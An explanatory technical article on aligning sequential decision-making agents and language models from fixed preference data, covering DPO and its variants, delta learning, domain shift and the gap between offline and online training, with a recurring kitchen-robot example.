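# Aligning sequential decision-making agents from offline preference data

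## What it means to align an agent offline

Offline preference-based learning trains a decision-making agent on recordings of past behaviour and previously collected judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. The judgements usually come from people, sometimes from another model. The agent does not act in the world until training has ended. Aligning it means getting it to act the way the people behind the judgements want, in tasks where nobody can write down a formula for what they want.

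The idea of learning from human preferences comes from control problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) identifies a 2017 experiment as the field's primary reference. In that experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human choices between pairs of short clips. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. Much of the evidence about learning from a fixed set of comparisons now concerns language models. But answering one question as a chatbot is a simpler problem than clearing a kitchen as a robot, and how much of this evidence applies to the robot depends on where the two problems differ.

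### The decision problem

An imaginary kitchen robot has one arm and one camera, and its job is to clear a table and load the dishwasher. Its makers have 1,000 recorded episodes, each one minute long and containing 300 actions, or five per second. A person steered the arm by remote control in most episodes, and an older, clumsier control program steered it in the rest. The makers cut five-second clips from the recordings, showed people 200 pairs of clips, and asked which clip in each pair was better.

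Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, describes such a job as a Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the state $s_t$ describes where the arm and plates are and whether the dishwasher door is open. The agent takes an action $a_t$, here a small movement of the joints or the gripper. A transition rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ then gives the probability of each possible next state. The episode ends after $T$ steps, where the horizon $T$ is 300 for the robot. A reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ measures how good each step was, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

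A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

A real robot has only camera images, not the full state, which would include a fork hidden behind a bowl. Researchers call this a partially observed process, and the policy uses observations instead of the state.

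A trajectory is the full record of one episode, with its states and actions in order. Its probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at each step, by the policy's probability of choosing the action and the transition rule's probability of producing the next state. Training can change only the policy's probabilities. The kitchen determines the transition probabilities, and an agent that cannot act can learn about them only from recorded transitions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls the source of those recordings the behaviour policy. For the robot, this is the mixture of human operators and the old program, and no one needs to know its formula.

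Many training methods also rely on the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average action in the same state. Suppose the arm is holding a wet glass above the rack, and the policy's expected total reward from there is 0.6. If letting go at once would cut that to 0.2, letting go has an advantage of −0.4.

### Comparisons in place of rewards

Nobody has written a reward function for this robot. Its makers could count the dishes it loads, but people also care about noise, which way the forks point, and whether it swings a knife past their hand. Choosing the better of two clips of the robot is much easier than scoring all of these things numerically. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) point out in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* that the clips can come from stored recordings, so asking a person a new question doesn't require the robot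 to move again. Each clip is called a segment, and two segments with a label marking the better one form a preference pair. For a language model, the pair is normally two responses to the same prompt.

A reward model is a network trained on these pairs to score behaviour. Turning scores into predicted choices needs an assumption, and nearly everyone starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If items A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

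$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If one clip of the robot racking a glass scores 2 and another scores 1, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 judges will choose the first clip. A difference of 3 would raise that to about 95. Equal scores give an even split. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same result as 2 and 1. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss $-\log P$ of the choices people made. The loss here is about 0.31 if the judge picked the first clip and about 1.31 if the judge picked the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

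For segments, $r_A$ is usually the partial return, the sum of the scores given to each step. (An alternative replaces that sum with regret, the value the segment's actions gave up relative to the best ones available.) A single label doesn't determine how the total is divided among the actions. Each five-second clip holds 25 actions, so a total of 2 could mean 0.08 for every action or 2 for the last and 0 for the others, and both fit the judge's choice equally well. More comparisons narrow the possibilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that states and actions that often occur in preferred trajectories end up with high rewards, and that this can spread useful signal along the whole episode instead of concentrating it at the end.

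*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual two-phase method, which fits a reward model to the labelled pairs and then uses it to score a far larger unlabelled dataset on which a policy can train. For the kitchen robot, a reward model fitted to 200 comparisons provides rewards for 300,000 recorded actions. Other methods, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs.

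### One response against 300 actions

Lambert and Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, both set the standard language-model problem beside the general one. Applied to the robot, the contrast looks like this:

| | Language model answering once | Kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A prompt from a dataset | A table of dirty dishes |
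| Action | The whole response | One small movement |
| Effect of the action | The episode ends; the next prompt comes from the dataset regardless | Every later state may change |
| Reward | One score for the response | A score at each step, discounted and summed |
| Horizon | 1 | 300 |

A language model also takes many actions, since it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the state after each token is simply the text so far with that token added. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that these dynamics are deterministic, so there is nothing about them to explore. In contrast, if the robot lays a pan across the lower rack in the first ten seconds, the plates will not fit forty seconds in, and this can be learned only from experience with that dishwasher.

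Small errors can also build up faster when an agent learns offline. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result from Ross and colleagues on imitation learning. Suppose a policy learns from correct actions at recorded states and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states of that kind. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the best general guarantee on its number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner can instead visit the states its own policy leads to and receive correct actions there, the guarantee grows with $H\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 300 steps, leaving aside a constant term, the bounds are 90 and 0.3 mistakes. These are worst-case limits, and a robot that can recover from a slip should do far better than 90. But one wrong movement can put the robot's arm somewhere no recording shows, where the low error rate no longer holds, and it may not recover before the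 episode ends.

With a horizon of 1, the two limits are identical, so a method can do well on single responses without being tested on errors that compound through an environment. Fixed data can still cause problems for language models, because training can push a model towards responses that aren't in the dataset.

A language model that searches the web, edits files and then acts on what it found faces the same kind of problem as a robot, even though it works in text, because what each tool returns depends on the call the model made. Zhang and colleagues therefore model such agents as partially observed processes with many steps.

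### Three meanings of "offline"

In reinforcement learning, "offline" usually means that the agent learns from a dataset of someone else's behaviour. Levine and colleagues describe data that a behaviour policy, possibly unknown, collected once. The data does not change during training, and the agent does not interact with the environment. *Beyond Reward* (2023) applies this definition to preferences. Its dataset is a static set of trajectories, perhaps from mediocre or even random policies, with an expert's preference labels on some pairs. The kitchen robot's 1,000 episodes are offline in this sense.

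Language-model researchers often train on a fixed dataset that the model itself produced. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, start from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and have it write several responses to each prompt. They then use a reward model, or an answer checker for mathematics, to select a better and a worse response to train on. A copy of the model writes the responses, and a setting $s$ determines how many training updates pass before that copy receives the new weights. In the offline condition, the copy is never updated, so every pair comes from the starting model. Updating it at every step makes training online, and updating it every 5, 10 or 100 steps makes training semi-online. The robot's equivalent of the offline condition would be to let its starting policy run the kitchen for a week, label clips from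 that week, and then stop collecting data. Such data usefully contains the policy's own typical mistakes, which recordings of skilled operators may lack.

Training can also draw fresh actions from the current model without running an environment. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, do this for agents that operate phone apps. At each recorded screen, the current model proposes an action. If it differs from the recorded action, the training code substitutes the recorded one before moving to the next recorded screen. The model's own earlier outputs stay in its history, as they would in real use. In the kitchen example, this would mean sampling a movement from the current policy at each stored camera frame and scoring it with the arm switched off. The method is limited because, when the model's action differs from the recorded one, no recording shows where it would have led. Lu and colleagues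 also call their method semi-online, although nothing in it refreshes the recordings.

Some papers use "offline" more loosely. In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) fix the preference labels before training begins, but their policy then improves by acting in a simulated environment. Similarly, for chatbots, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) notes that reinforcement learning from a fixed preference dataset still needs extensive sampling of new responses in its policy step. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) finds no agreed definition. It counts this procedure as online, while some researchers call it offline if the reward model stays fixed. The disagreement is mostly about words for a chatbot, since generating another response takes only computing time, but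 for a robot it determines whether the arm moves during training.

### Why train this way, and what makes it hard

The most obvious reason to train an agent offline is that trial and error can be dangerous. A robot cannot safely crash thousands of times, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments on patients. Trial and error can also take an enormous amount of machine time, as it would for a household robot that had to practise every task in every home. Levine and colleagues suggest that old recordings could replace some of this practice. In their example, a robot might learn to cook a soup with onions and carrots from episodes of two other soups, one with onions and one with carrots.

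Offline preference learning is also easier to fit into the judges' schedules, because they can label the clips whenever it suits them. Playing 200 pairs of five-second clips takes a little over half an hour, plus time to decide. Xu and colleagues point out that online preference learning needs feedback throughout training, so somebody has to stay available.

An agent trained offline cannot test a new action. Suppose that in all 1,000 episodes the arm picked up glasses by the outside. The reward model has no examples of a gripper hooked inside the rim, but it will still score that grasp, and the score may be wrongly high. A robot learning online would try the grasp and break a glass, and that failure could correct the score. Offline, the error remains, and training steers the policy towards that grasp. The same problem affects any network that predicts long-run value.

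Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. To improve on the recordings, a policy has to do something the recordings do not show, and the further it departs from them, the less evidence there is for estimating the result. Most methods respond by keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy or a fixed reference policy, or by pessimism, which gives low scores to behaviour with little data. If either is too strong, the robot merely imitates its operators and the clumsy program.

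An agent trained offline can go somewhat beyond copying its data without resorting to guesswork. Shin and colleagues took recordings of a simulated point robot travelling between random places on a grid, and collected human comparisons that favoured counter-clockwise motion. The resulting policy ran in counter-clockwise orbits, which no recording had explicitly demonstrated. The data presumably contained all the short movements that make up an orbit, and the policy learned from the comparisons to combine them. It could not learn a grasp that nobody ever recorded in this way, because the data would not contain the movements needed.

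## Training language models on a fixed set of comparisons

Most chatbots go through three stages of training: pretraining on a large body of text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to imitate example answers, and learning from comparisons. Until 2023, the third stage usually meant fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it, with the model writing new responses throughout. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither the reward model nor the new responses. DPO is now the usual starting point for learning from a fixed set of preference pairs.

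### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the objective that the older procedure also used. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, the aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The second term penalizes the new policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the new policy, so it is zero when the two policies agree. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, training could push the model towards strange responses on which the reward is unreliable, or towards producing one high-scoring response over and over.

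This maximisation has an exact solution. The objective equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It is the reference policy with the probabilities of high-reward responses scaled up. Dividing by the normaliser $Z(x)$, the sum of the scaled values over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

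Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the scaling factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives values that add up to $Z(x)=2.79$. Dividing by this sum gives new probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the least likely answer becomes the most likely. A real language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute $Z(x)$ this way.

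DPO avoids the problem by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, the first term is about −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097 for the three answers. Adding $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is 0.103, recovers the rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. The last step is to put the network under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and to lower the usual loss on the judges' choices. Write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid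 x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\right]\right)\right]$$

This is the same loss that trains a reward model, with $\beta\rho(y)$ in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity an implicit reward. They prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function has a version in this form that predicts the same choices and leads to the same best policy.

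For example, with $\beta=0.1$, a policy partway through training might make the preferred response in a pair about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy does (a log-ratio of +2) and the other response about 0.37 times as likely (a log-ratio of −1). The margin is then $0.1\times(2-(-1))=0.3$, and $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, so the loss is about 0.554. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.693.

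Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, weighted by how wrong the implicit reward currently is. For this pair the weight is $\sigma(-0.3)$, or 0.426, and it would be 0.574 if the two log-ratios were swapped. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −4 and −7 would also give 0.554, even though the preferred response has become less likely.

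The method assumes that the recorded responses came from the reference policy or a policy close to it. If they came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference.

### The first results

The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with ones written by people. The DPO model won about 61% of the time. A model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this job, won 57%. When human judges compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

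For dialogue, "Direct Preference Optimization" trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's replies to the dataset's own preferred replies more than half the time, which no other computationally efficient method in the test achieved. DPO did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. This best-of-128 method was a stand-in for PPO, because the only PPO model available for the task did no better than the base Pythia model. The experiment therefore showed that DPO worked on real dialogue data, but it did not show that DPO beat well-tuned reinforcement learning.

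### Changing the loss

Most later methods keep the idea of training directly on the labels but change one of DPO's ingredients.

**IPO** changes the shape of the loss. Suppose judges always prefer one response to another. The Bradley-Terry model can only express certainty with an infinite difference in reward, so DPO can always lower its loss by pushing the log-ratios further apart. With $\beta=0.1$, getting the loss on one pair down to 0.05 takes a log-ratio difference of about 30, which multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by roughly ten trillion. The penalty for leaving the reference policy has then stopped doing much. A fixed dataset can easily cause this, because most pairs carry a single label and look perfectly certain. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives this overfitting as the motive for Identity Preference Optimization,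 or IPO, which uses a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the target difference is 5. The pair above has a difference of 3 and an IPO loss of 4. The loss is zero at 5 and rises beyond it, so training stops increasing the difference there. The derivation also avoids the Bradley-Terry model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reward in IPO is the probability that a response beats one drawn from the reference policy.

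IPO makes most sense for pairs on which judges nearly always agree. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic test in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid overfitting. The test involved a choice among options with no later consequences, and it is weak evidence about large models. IPO's finite target can also be too small to correct the reference policy's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss while the policy still ranks a pair incorrectly. If the reference policy makes the worse response $e^8$ times as likely as the better one, a target of 5 leaves it $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely.

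Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions about the data, that DPO and IPO share a problem. If the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, a policy that minimises either loss cannot improve on the poor prompts without getting worse on the good ones. Both losses apply the same penalty everywhere, and for nearly any set of labels, moving the policy away from the reference can lower either loss, even where the reference was right. The theorem applies to exact minimisers, so stopping training early may limit the damage in practice.

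**KTO** changes the labels. People who use a chatbot rarely compare two answers, but they do press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss for such single labels from prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Let $\rho$ again be the log-ratio of one response, and let $z_0$ be the current KL divergence from the reference policy, averaged over prompts. The loss for that response is

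$$\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0))\right]\ \text{if good},\qquad \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))\right]\ \text{if bad}$$

The loss falls when a good response's log-ratio rises relative to $z_0$ or a bad one's drops. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for having many more labels of one kind. With $\beta=0.1$, $z_0=1$ and both weights at 1, a good response with a log-ratio of 2 has a loss of about 0.475, and a bad one with a log-ratio of −1 has a loss of about 0.450. Because the loss flattens out at both ends, a response whose log-ratio strongly contradicts its label produces only a small gradient, whereas DPO's gradient is largest in such cases. The small gradient should limit the harm from an occasional false label.

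Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples, and KTO trained on these matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. If the pretrained model was good enough, KTO worked without SFT first, whereas DPO always needed SFT for its best results. The paper also tests an even simpler baseline, an offline variant of PPO with a fixed reward of +1 for preferred responses and −1 for the others. In GPT-4's evaluations, this baseline was as good as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. KTO looks like the natural choice for the kitchen robot if its operators only marked each episode as a success or a failure.

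**SimPO** drops the reference policy and scores each response by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. Dropping the reference saves the memory and computation of running a second model. Dividing by length makes SimPO suitable for pairs in which one response is much longer than the other. But no term in the loss holds the policy near its starting point, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far it moves. A common compromise is to keep DPO's reference policy and divide each log-ratio by the response's length.

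**ORPO** also drops the reference policy, and it merges SFT with preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, give a loss that needs only the policy's own probabilities for the two responses, $p_w$ for the preferred one and $p_l$ for the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{o_w}{o_l}\right),\qquad o=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

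The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, and the second compares the odds of the two responses. In practice $p$ is an average probability per token, since the probability of a whole response is tiny. If $p$ is 0.6 for the preferred response and 0.2 for the other, the odds are 1.5 and 0.25. The imitation term is then about 0.51 and the comparison term about 0.15 before weighting. ORPO suits a dataset whose preferred responses are good enough to copy. If they are worse than what the model already writes, the imitation term is likely to make the model worse.

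### Learning from the difference between two weak models

DPO can improve a model even when both responses in every pair are worse than the model's own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the difference in quality within a pair can be enough to learn from.

Their simplest experiment counts section headings in bold type. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote 5.9 of them per response. SFT on responses with three headings brought the count closer to three, at 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed cut the count to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the original count almost unchanged. The model learned from the difference within each pair whether to write more or fewer headings, but not where to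 stop, so it went far beyond the three headings that the pairs preferred.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished SFT but not preference training. They had a small model write every preferred response and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, with no judge evaluating the pairs. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

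| Preferred over rejected | Score of the model writing the preferred responses | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Several much stronger models | 63.0 |

Labelling Tülu 3's original preference pairs with GPT-4o had cost about $10,000. Ranking responses by the size of the model that wrote them was a good substitute, matching GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs. The method also worked with SimPO.

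Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which two teachers label data for a student. Each teacher's labels point partly in the right direction and partly in a wrong one. Subtracting the weaker teacher's signal from the stronger one's leaves a component that points the right way, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The leftover errors can still spoil learning if they line up with the student's own, but this rarely happens in a model with many parameters. In practice, training Tülu to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse, despite the real gap in quality. They guess that both responses were far better than Tülu's own, so training made good behaviour less likely.

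The Allen Institute for AI used this idea in Olmo 3, a family of fully open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how its reasoning model learned from 200,000 prompts, with preferred responses by Qwen3 32B and rejected ones by Qwen3 0.6B. A development version with 7 billion parameters had an average benchmark score of 70.3. More SFT on the preferred responses lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. DPO also helped when reinforcement learning followed. On the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning straight after SFT gave 71.9 and DPO alone gave 72.7, while DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave 74.1. These last three scores come from single runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise. According to Interconnects' newsletter post *Olmo 3*, HuggingFace used a very similar recipe for its SmolLM3 model.

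For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the developers first tried the more conventional method of having GPT-4.1 rank responses from a pool of modern models. This did no better than their older data, probably because all the responses were good and the pairs had little contrast. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst response raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4. Pairs based only on model size gave 57.6, and using both kinds together gave 60.4. Scores on some benchmarks peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, so the developers also tuned the size of the dataset.

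A pair built from two fixed models has a weakness: the model can learn to recognise the writer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much any one feature of style gives away. If the larger model uses the feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$, guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

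$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If one model used bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, the guess would be right 75% of the time without using any information about quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. In real data, Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. For two other pairs of models, a simple classifier given only formatting separated preferred from rejected answers to mathematics problems well in one case and perfectly in the other.

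A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on its original data, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge labeled them. When trained on the same prompts with responses from single pairs of models and no judge, it lost 0.1 points. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, recovered part of the gain for three of the four models tested.

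This conflicts with what Geng and colleagues found, which was that data from a single pair of small models worked as well as judged data. They repeated the result on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two groups used different pairs of models to write the responses and mostly trained different models, and neither paper shows which difference matters. Mixing sources, as the Olmo 3 developers did, seems the safer choice for now. The makers of the kitchen robot could easily make the same mistake. If they labelled every clip of a human operator as better than every clip of the old control program, the policy might learn to copy the operators' hesitations along with their skill.

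### When the prompts change

Karouzos and colleagues also tested a model on a kind of prompt that its preference data didn't cover. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on human preferences about summaries of informal Reddit posts, then had it summarise news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the model won when all its preference training used Reddit data. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. GRPO and PPO both train on responses that the model generates during training.

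| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

DPO's score falls by 32 points from Reddit posts to news articles, while GRPO's falls by only 4. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods are brittle, which seems too harsh. DPO's drop is large mainly because it scores so high on Reddit posts. On news articles, the three methods score within two points of each other, and DPO scores 22 points above SFT without training on any preferences about news. The drop is still a good reason not to trust a score measured on the training domain.

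Data from the new domain helped most. A larger model wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers treated these as preferred over the existing human-written ones. DPO on these pairs won 78.5% of the time on news. Similar synthetic pairs about Reddit posts gave only 62.9%, so most of the benefit came from using news articles. But plain SFT on the synthetic news summaries did better, at 83.4%, which suggests that the model was mostly imitating the larger one. The summaries also became repetitive. About 10% followed one template that began by announcing what the article discusses, compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones.

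The choice of loss mattered more in a safety test of whether models trained to refuse requests about cybercrime would also respond safely to requests about violence. After SFT on synthetic data, OLMo-3-7B gave safe answers to 95.6% of the requests about violence. Adding DPO undid some of this learned behaviour and cut the rate to 63.1%, while with KTO and ORPO it stayed above 95%. DPO did not cause a similar drop in Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect depends on the model.

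### Where the derivation fails for an agent with many steps

DPO requires both responses in a pair to start from the same prompt, because only then does $Z(x)$ cancel. Two clips of the kitchen robot usually start from different states. Suppose $\beta\log Z$ is 0.5 where the first clip starts and 0.1 where the second does. An implicit-reward margin of 0.3 then corresponds to a true reward difference of 0.7. DPO would predict that 57% of judges prefer the first clip instead of the correct 67%, and training would change the margin even though it was already correct. Conversation data can avoid this problem, as in *Olmo 3*'s multi-turn data, where both conversations in a pair are identical up to the last turn. Robot data could avoid it in the same way only if the two recordings branched from the same state.

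The formula for the best policy also assumes that the policy controls everything that happens. A language model controls every token of its answer, but a robot that lets go of a glass can't control whether it lands upright or tips over. DPO can still run on such data because the kitchen's transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the log-ratio of a whole trajectory is the sum of the log-ratios of its actions. Suppose two episodes have identical actions up to the moment of release, but one ends with an upright glass and the other with a broken one, and the judge prefers the first. The shared actions contribute equally to both sides of the comparison, so DPO can only attribute the preference to what the arm did after the glass landed. A tool-using language model has the same problem whenever a tool's output involves chance.

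DPO's derivation assumes that the episode ends with the response, so the reward covers all of the response's consequences. A judge who watches a five-second clip of a robot sees only part of an episode. For example, a pan laid across the lower rack of a dishwasher may look fine in the clip but get in the way when the plates are loaded later. Extending DPO to such clips requires deciding what the judge was scoring. Some multi-step losses reduce to DPO when the horizon is 1.

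The KL penalty is also a weaker safeguard for a robot than for a chatbot. It keeps the policy close to the reference policy on states in the data, but errors can compound and move the robot into states outside the data.

Olmo 3 gives a first hint of how much preference training carries over to agents that use tools. The preference data for its non-reasoning models contained no dedicated tool-use examples, yet DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.2% to 79.8% on factual questions that it answered by searching the web over up to ten turns. On a benchmark of choosing the right functions and arguments, sometimes over several steps, its score rose only from 48.9 to 49.6. The first gain may come from better answers in general. The small second gain is roughly what one would expect from comparisons that contained no sequences of tool calls.

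## What language models lose without fresh samples

DPO trains a model on a fixed dataset, so after a few hundred updates the model may be writing responses unlike any in the dataset, with no labels for them. Online training avoids this by scoring new responses throughout training with a reward model or an answer checker. It takes more compute but usually works better. Semi-online training has so far done about as well as online training.

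### One loss, old samples or new ones

A comparison of DPO with PPO can't isolate the effect of fresh samples, because the two methods differ in loss as well as data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, avoided this problem by using the IPO loss for both offline and online training. The offline runs trained on the fixed responses in a preference dataset. In the online runs, the current policy generated two new responses to each prompt, and a preference model predicted which one a judge would prefer. The preference model was trained on the same fixed dataset, so the online runs used no extra human judgements.

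The policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter model was used in place of the human judge. It relabelled the four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons. It also judged how often each trained policy beat a strong fixed baseline.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, because different methods and settings move a policy away from its starting point at different speeds. Win rates first rose with divergence and then fell, as training began to exploit errors in the preference model or gaps in the dataset. At the same divergence, online training generally won more often, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried only one setting for online training and many for offline training.

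They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data covers more responses | Save the online data, shuffle it and train offline on it | Little improvement, except on chatbot comparisons |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on responses from a finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at recognising good responses | Use each policy to classify the dataset's pairs | Offline policies classified better but wrote worse responses |
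| Losses that contrast two responses are at fault | Only imitate the better response in each pair | The gap remained, except on chatbot comparisons |
| The policies are too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

Offline training on the saved data from an online run, in its original order, reproduces that run because it makes the same updates. Shuffling the data kept every response and label but broke the match between the responses and the policy's current behaviour, and most of the benefit disappeared. A little shuffling did no harm, so the data can apparently be slightly out of date.

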